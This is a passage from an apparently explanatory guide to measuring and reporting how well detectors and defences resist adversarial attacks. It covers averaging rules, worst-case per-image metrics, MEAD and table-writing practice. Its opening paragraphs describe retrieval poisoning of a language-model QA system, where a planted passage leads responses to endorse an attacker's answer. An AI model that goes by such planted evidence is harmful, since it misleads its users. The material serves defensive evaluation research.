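Dahal and Xiong tested their adaptation of a defence called TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage. The defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. If they had reported only the share of successes prevented, the defence would have appeared to stop a third of the successful attacks.

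That result depends heavily on what counts as a success. Dahal and Xiong first counted any response that contained the attacker's answer. When they read the 20 introduced cases, they found that only six endorsed that answer, while the other 14 mentioned it but questioned or rejected the planted evidence. They also had a second language model judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, which gave 35 successes without the defence and 11 with it. TrustRAG therefore appears useless under the first rule and quite effective under the second. The second model's verdict was uncertain for nine undefended responses and ten defended ones, so the responses not counted as successes aren't all known to be safe.

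Subtracting errors on clean inputs can also make a combined score misleading. Under the first counting rule, TrustRAG increased the number of responses containing the attacker's answer by 12 out of 100 when nobody had planted a passage. This narrowed the gap between clean and attacked questions by 12 points, which looks like an improvement, but the attack still succeeded 60 times. Dahal and Xiong therefore report the change on clean questions, the change on attacked questions and the final success rate separately.

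## Combining attacks and comparing detectors

To compare detectors, researchers usually test each one against several attacks and combine the results into one number, most often a plain average of detection rates or AUROCs. That average depends on which attacks they include, and dropping one weak attack can change which detector scores highest.

### Two detectors and three attacks

Suppose detectors A and B protect the same classifier, each with a false positive rate of 5%. A researcher runs three oblivious attacks on 1,000 images, so both detectors receive the same altered images.

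| Attack | Attack success rate | A flags | B flags | Undetected with A | Undetected with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 75% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 70% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The "flags" columns are success-only detection rates, and the last two columns are undetected success rates. Here is what different summaries make of the same results:

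| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Average detection rate with a 40% minimum success rate | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| All flagged successes divided by all successes | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| Highest undetected success rate | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Highest undetected success rate with a 40% minimum success rate | 12.0% | 15.0% |

Detector B beats detector A by ten points on the plain average. Requiring a success rate of at least 40% excludes attack 3, and A then wins by five points. However, attack 3 has the highest undetected success rate against A, at 14%.

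When the table includes all three attacks, the worst rates are 14% for A and 15% for B, a difference too small to measure reliably with 1,000 images. So the two detectors are about equally good against an attacker who can choose any one of these attacks, and both averages exaggerate the difference. A is the better choice only if there is a reason to rule out attack 3, and a 20% success rate is not enough reason.

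### What a plain average assumes

A plain average gives every tested setting the same weight, so adding settings changes it too. Detector A is five points better than B on each strong attack and 40 points worse on the weak one. With nine strong settings and one weak one, A would have the higher average even with no settings excluded. PGD at five budgets and BIM at four would supply the nine strong settings, but Carlini and colleagues warn that running both adds little because the two attacks are nearly identical.

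Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results on CIFAR-10 show how much an average can depend on which attacks it includes. At a 5% false positive rate, their detector caught about 39% of successful adversarial images from each of PGD, APGD and AutoAttack refined with PGD, but only 2.7% from the C&W-style attack. The average over all four attacks is 29.8%, but it would be 20.8% over PGD and the C&W-style attack alone. Neither average is close to the detection rate for any attack they ran, and they sensibly report the four results separately.

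Their first three attacks had an L∞ limit and the C&W-style attack an L2 limit, so the average would also mix two threat models. DEEPSEC's robustness scores averaged across threat models in the same way. As Carlini explained, 60% robustness there means that an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a distance measure at random (L∞ half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5%) and then a random attack of that type, which no real attacker would do.

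DEEPSEC also highlighted a defence called NAT on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average security across all attacks. Carlini objected that the best attacks known at the time left NAT with lower accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' training method under every distance measure.

Averages make sense for an operator who knows which attacks people use and expects them to keep using the same ones. The weights should come from the operator's records. If 80% of attackers used attack 1 and 10% used each of the other two, about 10% of attacks would succeed undetected with detector A and 13.5% with detector B. But attackers who learn which attack works best will switch to it.

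### The worst attack and the worst case for each image

Carlini and colleagues recommend finding the worst result for each input and only then averaging over inputs. A defended system gets credit for an image only if it withstands every attack on that image. For a classifier with a detector, this gives

worst case per image = (1/N) × the number of images on which at least one attack fools the classifier and evades the detector,

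where N is the number of images attacked. If uₐ is the undetected success rate of attack a, then

maxₐ uₐ ≤ worst case per image ≤ Σₐ uₐ.

The lower limit applies if the best attack succeeds on every image where any attack does. The upper limit applies if no two attacks succeed on the same image. The worst case per image is therefore between 14% and 35.5% for detector A and between 15% and 35.3% for detector B. The researcher can't tell from the separate rates which detector is better on this measure, and so has to record the outcome of each attack on each image.

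Carlini and colleagues say that the most effective single attack often gives nearly the same result as taking the worst case for each image. They still prefer the per-image figure because it avoids inconclusive comparisons in which one defence is better against attack X and the other against attack Y. Such comparisons are even less useful when one attack is strong and the other weak.

Adding a weak attack can't make a detector look better on the per-image measure. The figure stays the same if the new attack succeeds only on images where another attack already did, and rises otherwise. Researchers who report this measure therefore don't need to drop weak attacks to avoid distorting the result.

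The figure has two drawbacks. It can only grow as the researcher adds attacks, so results from a study with three attacks aren't comparable with those from a study with 13. It also assumes an attacker who can check each version of an image against both the classifier and the detector before submitting one. Someone who can't do this has to choose an attack in advance, or submit several versions and risk an alarm on each. For that attacker, the result of the worst single attack is the better measure.

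### How MEAD combines attacks

MEAD, the evaluation framework of Granese and colleagues, applies a similar rule to detectors, counting an image as detected only if the detector flags every version of it that fools the classifier. It groups attacks by distance measure and budget. In the L1 groups, for example, it uses PGD to make four versions of each image, each with a different objective. The objectives are cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error; two measures of how far the class probabilities have moved; and Gini impurity, which is higher when the classifier is less certain.

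In effect, each image gets the lowest detector score among its successful versions, so

AUROC = P(lowest score among successful versions of x > score of a random clean image),

where x is a random image with at least one successful version.

Granese and colleagues tested five detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. NSS, LID and KD-BU learn from attacked images, while feature squeezing and MagNet need only clean ones. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacked images under MEAD's rule, so lower is better.

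| Detector | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Rotation and shifting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 81.6% | 82.0% | 62.0% | 38.8% | 66.1% |
| MagNet | 93.7% | 93.1% | 46.1% | 45.7% | 69.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 64.8% | 65.8% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 73.6% |
| LID | 95.4% | 83.1% | 90.8% | 58.1% | 81.8% |
| KD-BU | 95.7% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

None of these detectors would be usable at such a threshold. Their ranking also depends heavily on which attacks the average includes. NSS has the best average but is best in only one column, which contains a single attack that rotates and shifts the image. That attack fooled the classifier on just 24% of images, yet it has the same weight as all seven L1 budgets together. Without it, feature squeezing has the best (lowest) average at 70.6%, followed by NSS at 75.2% and MagNet at 77.6%. A 40% minimum success rate would remove this attack, along with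 some small-budget settings in the other columns.

The average also hides a severe failure of NSS. At an L∞ budget of 0.125, the group includes Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and needs no gradient. NSS had an AUROC of 0.094 on this group, far below chance, although it did well at budgets of 0.03125 and 0.25, where the groups don't include Square Attack.

Catching every version of an attack is harder than doing well on average, because a detector can be weak against a single objective. Across the L1 budgets, feature squeezing had an AUROC of about 0.93 against three of the objectives but 0.735 against Gini impurity. Its average is 0.88, but its AUROC under MEAD's rule is 0.754. LID did better against Gini impurity, at 0.889, than against the other three, at about 0.69. A study that used only the usual objective would therefore rank feature squeezing far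 ahead of LID, while using only Gini impurity would reverse the order.

A minimum success rate could easily decide which of these objectives a study includes. At an L1 budget of 15, Gini impurity fooled the classifier on 59% of images, and the Kullback–Leibler objective, one of the two that measure changed probabilities, fooled it on 60%. A 60% minimum would exclude Gini impurity, which feature squeezing handles badly, but keep the Kullback–Leibler objective, which it handles well.

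MEAD's scores for L1 and L∞ aren't directly comparable, because the L1 groups contain four versions of each image and the L∞ groups contain 12 or 13. If a detector independently caught each version 95% of the time, it would catch all four 81% of the time but all 13 only 51% of the time. Detection of similar images isn't independent, so the real difference is probably smaller. Some of the attacks may also have run badly. DeepFool had no limit on the size of its changes, yet it fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 48% of images. All the attacks were oblivious, so even the detectors' poor scores could overstate how well they work.

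Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida later built a detector for this kind of test. Their *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) combines four simple detectors, each trained on PGD images made with one of the four objectives, and uses a formula to weight them for each input. On CIFAR-10, the combination's largest gain over NSS was 79.5 points of AUROC, on the group with Square Attack, where NSS had scored only 0.094. At an L1 budget of 40, the combination scored 0.921 and NSS scored 0.761. At small L∞ budgets, the combination did slightly worse than NSS.

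### Rates computed on different images

Under MEAD's rule, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.754 across the L1 budgets, higher than its 0.735 against Gini impurity alone. The rule requires it to catch the Gini versions and others as well, but Granese and colleagues explain that its score can still be higher because the two scores cover different images. If the Gini version of an image fails, the image is left out of the Gini score. It stays in the MEAD score if another version succeeds, and counts as a detection if the detector catches every successful version.

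Adding an attack can raise a MEAD score even though it makes the defended system less safe. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 50 of 100 images and the detector catches 25 of those, a detection rate of 50%. A new attack fools the classifier on the other 50 images, and the detector catches 45. The detection rate rises to 70%, but the share of images with an undetected success also rises, from 25% to 30%. Dividing the number of images with an undetected success by the number of all attacked images avoids this problem.

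DEEPSEC had a more serious case of unequal denominators. It compared LLC, a single-step attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability, with ILLC, a stronger version that takes many small steps. Against a classifier trained on PGD examples, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC. Carlini found that DEEPSEC had tested the defence only on images that had already fooled an undefended model. LLC had produced 134 of these out of 1,000, and ILLC all 1,000.

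LLC fooled the defended classifier about 52 times and ILLC 163 times. If few of LLC's other 866 images would have fooled the defended classifier, the success rates over all 1,000 images are about 5% and 16%. ILLC was therefore about three times as effective as LLC, although the published percentages make it look less than half as effective. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference, since the 95% confidence interval for LLC's 39% is about 31% to 47%.

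Success-only detection rates have this weakness whenever two attacks fool the classifier on different images. Comparing two detectors on one oblivious attack is safe, because both are tested on the same successful images. With adaptive attacks, each detector is tested on images made to evade it, and the attack may succeed more often against one system than another. In the *GraphRectify* tests, attacks left the classifier with 9.0% accuracy when they targeted the paper's own detector, and 14.1% when they targeted a detector transferred without adaptation. The undetected success rate over the same set of attacked images is a fairer measure for such comparisons.

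### Writing the results table

A researcher can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

1. Before running the detector, write down the threat model, every attack setting and any rule for leaving settings out.
2. Choose one set of images that the classifier gets right, and attack all of them in every setting.
3. Set the alarm threshold on one set of clean images and measure the false positive rate on another.
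4. For each setting, print the number of images attacked, the number of successes and the number of successes flagged.
5. For each threat model, add a row for the worst case per image.
6. List every setting that ran but isn't in the table, with its success rate, the reason for leaving it out and whether that decision came before or after the detection results.

The table for detector A could look like this. The last row assumes that for 960 images at least one attack succeeded, and that A caught every successful attack on 700 of them.

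| Attack | Images attacked | Successes | Successes flagged | Detection rate (95% interval) | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 855 | 90% (88–92%) | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 80% (77–83%) | 12.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% (24–37%) | 14.0% |
| Worst case per image | 1,000 | 960 | 700 | 73% (70–76%) | 26.0% |

Carlini and colleagues want a paper to name every attack and its settings, but they allow it to omit detailed results for an attack that closely resembles another and gives similar numbers. They prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a huge table of near-copies. This doesn't justify leaving out attack 3, because its 30% detection rate is very different from the rates for the other two attacks.

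### Judging someone else's table

Studies from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much of this they disclose. A reader can check the following points in turn.

**The denominator of the detection rate.** *Extending XReason* (2025), a study of network traffic, reports its counts clearly. The attack altered 8,853 inputs and fooled the model on 2,821 of them (31.86%), and the detector flagged 1,731 of those 2,821 (61.36%). From these counts, 12.3% of the attacked inputs succeeded undetected. A minimum success rate of 40% would have excluded this result, but the overall rate hides a large difference between classes. The attack made 66.84% of the traffic labelled as malicious look normal, which is the error that lets an intruder in, and made only 13.41% of the traffic labelled as normal look malicious.

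**Attack success rate in every setting.** *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports the attack success rate beside the AUROC in each cell of its robustness tables. Its task is slightly different because the attacks target the detector itself. *GraphRectify* gives an AUROC for each attack but reports the classifier's accuracy under attack only as an average. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* doesn't report how often the attacks fooled the model it tested.

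The easiest signs of exclusions to spot are blank cells and attacks that appear in the methods section but not in the results. It is harder to establish when the researchers decided on the exclusions. *GraphRectify* used its test images only for the final evaluation, so they couldn't influence which detector the researchers chose. In the sparse-autoencoder study, the researchers chose the layers and number of features in preliminary tests, using one attack and one pair of datasets that also appear in the main results. Unless the preliminary tests used different images, the main result for that attack and pair of datasets isn't an independent test.

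**The number of successes.** *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-tested AmI, a detector that an earlier study had reported breaking. The earlier study had released its code but not its adversarial examples or how many there were, so a new set of 6,705 had to be generated for the re-test. The number of clean images also matters. Ben Hmida and Khan tested each CIFAR-10 attack with 200 clean and 200 attacked images, so a 1% false positive rate means that two clean images were flagged.

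**The false positive rate on new clean images can differ from the target rate.** Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed for 5% and measured between 5.1% and 5.6% on their three datasets. *A Few Large Shifts* builds its detector first, then chooses the threshold using a separate set of clean images. The sparse-autoencoder study aimed for 2%, but in one test its best detector caught all 100 attacked images with a precision of 84.0%. With 100 clean images in the test, that means 19 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 19%, even though the F1 score was 91.3%. The detector had learned from medical images and the test used everyday photographs, so the old threshold no longer fitted.

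After these checks, a reader can rank the detectors again by their results against the worst attack. *GraphRectify* has an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. Their worst results are 0.836 and 0.810, so *GraphRectify* still ranks higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.037 to 0.026.

If a setting is missing, readers can still work out how bad its result would have to be to change the winner. A detector that leads by an average of L points over k attacks loses its lead if it trails by more than k × L points on one missing attack. In the example with the 40% cut-off, A leads by an average of five points over two attacks but trails by 40 on the missing one. That is more than 2 × 5 = 10 points, so including the missing attack reverses the ranking.
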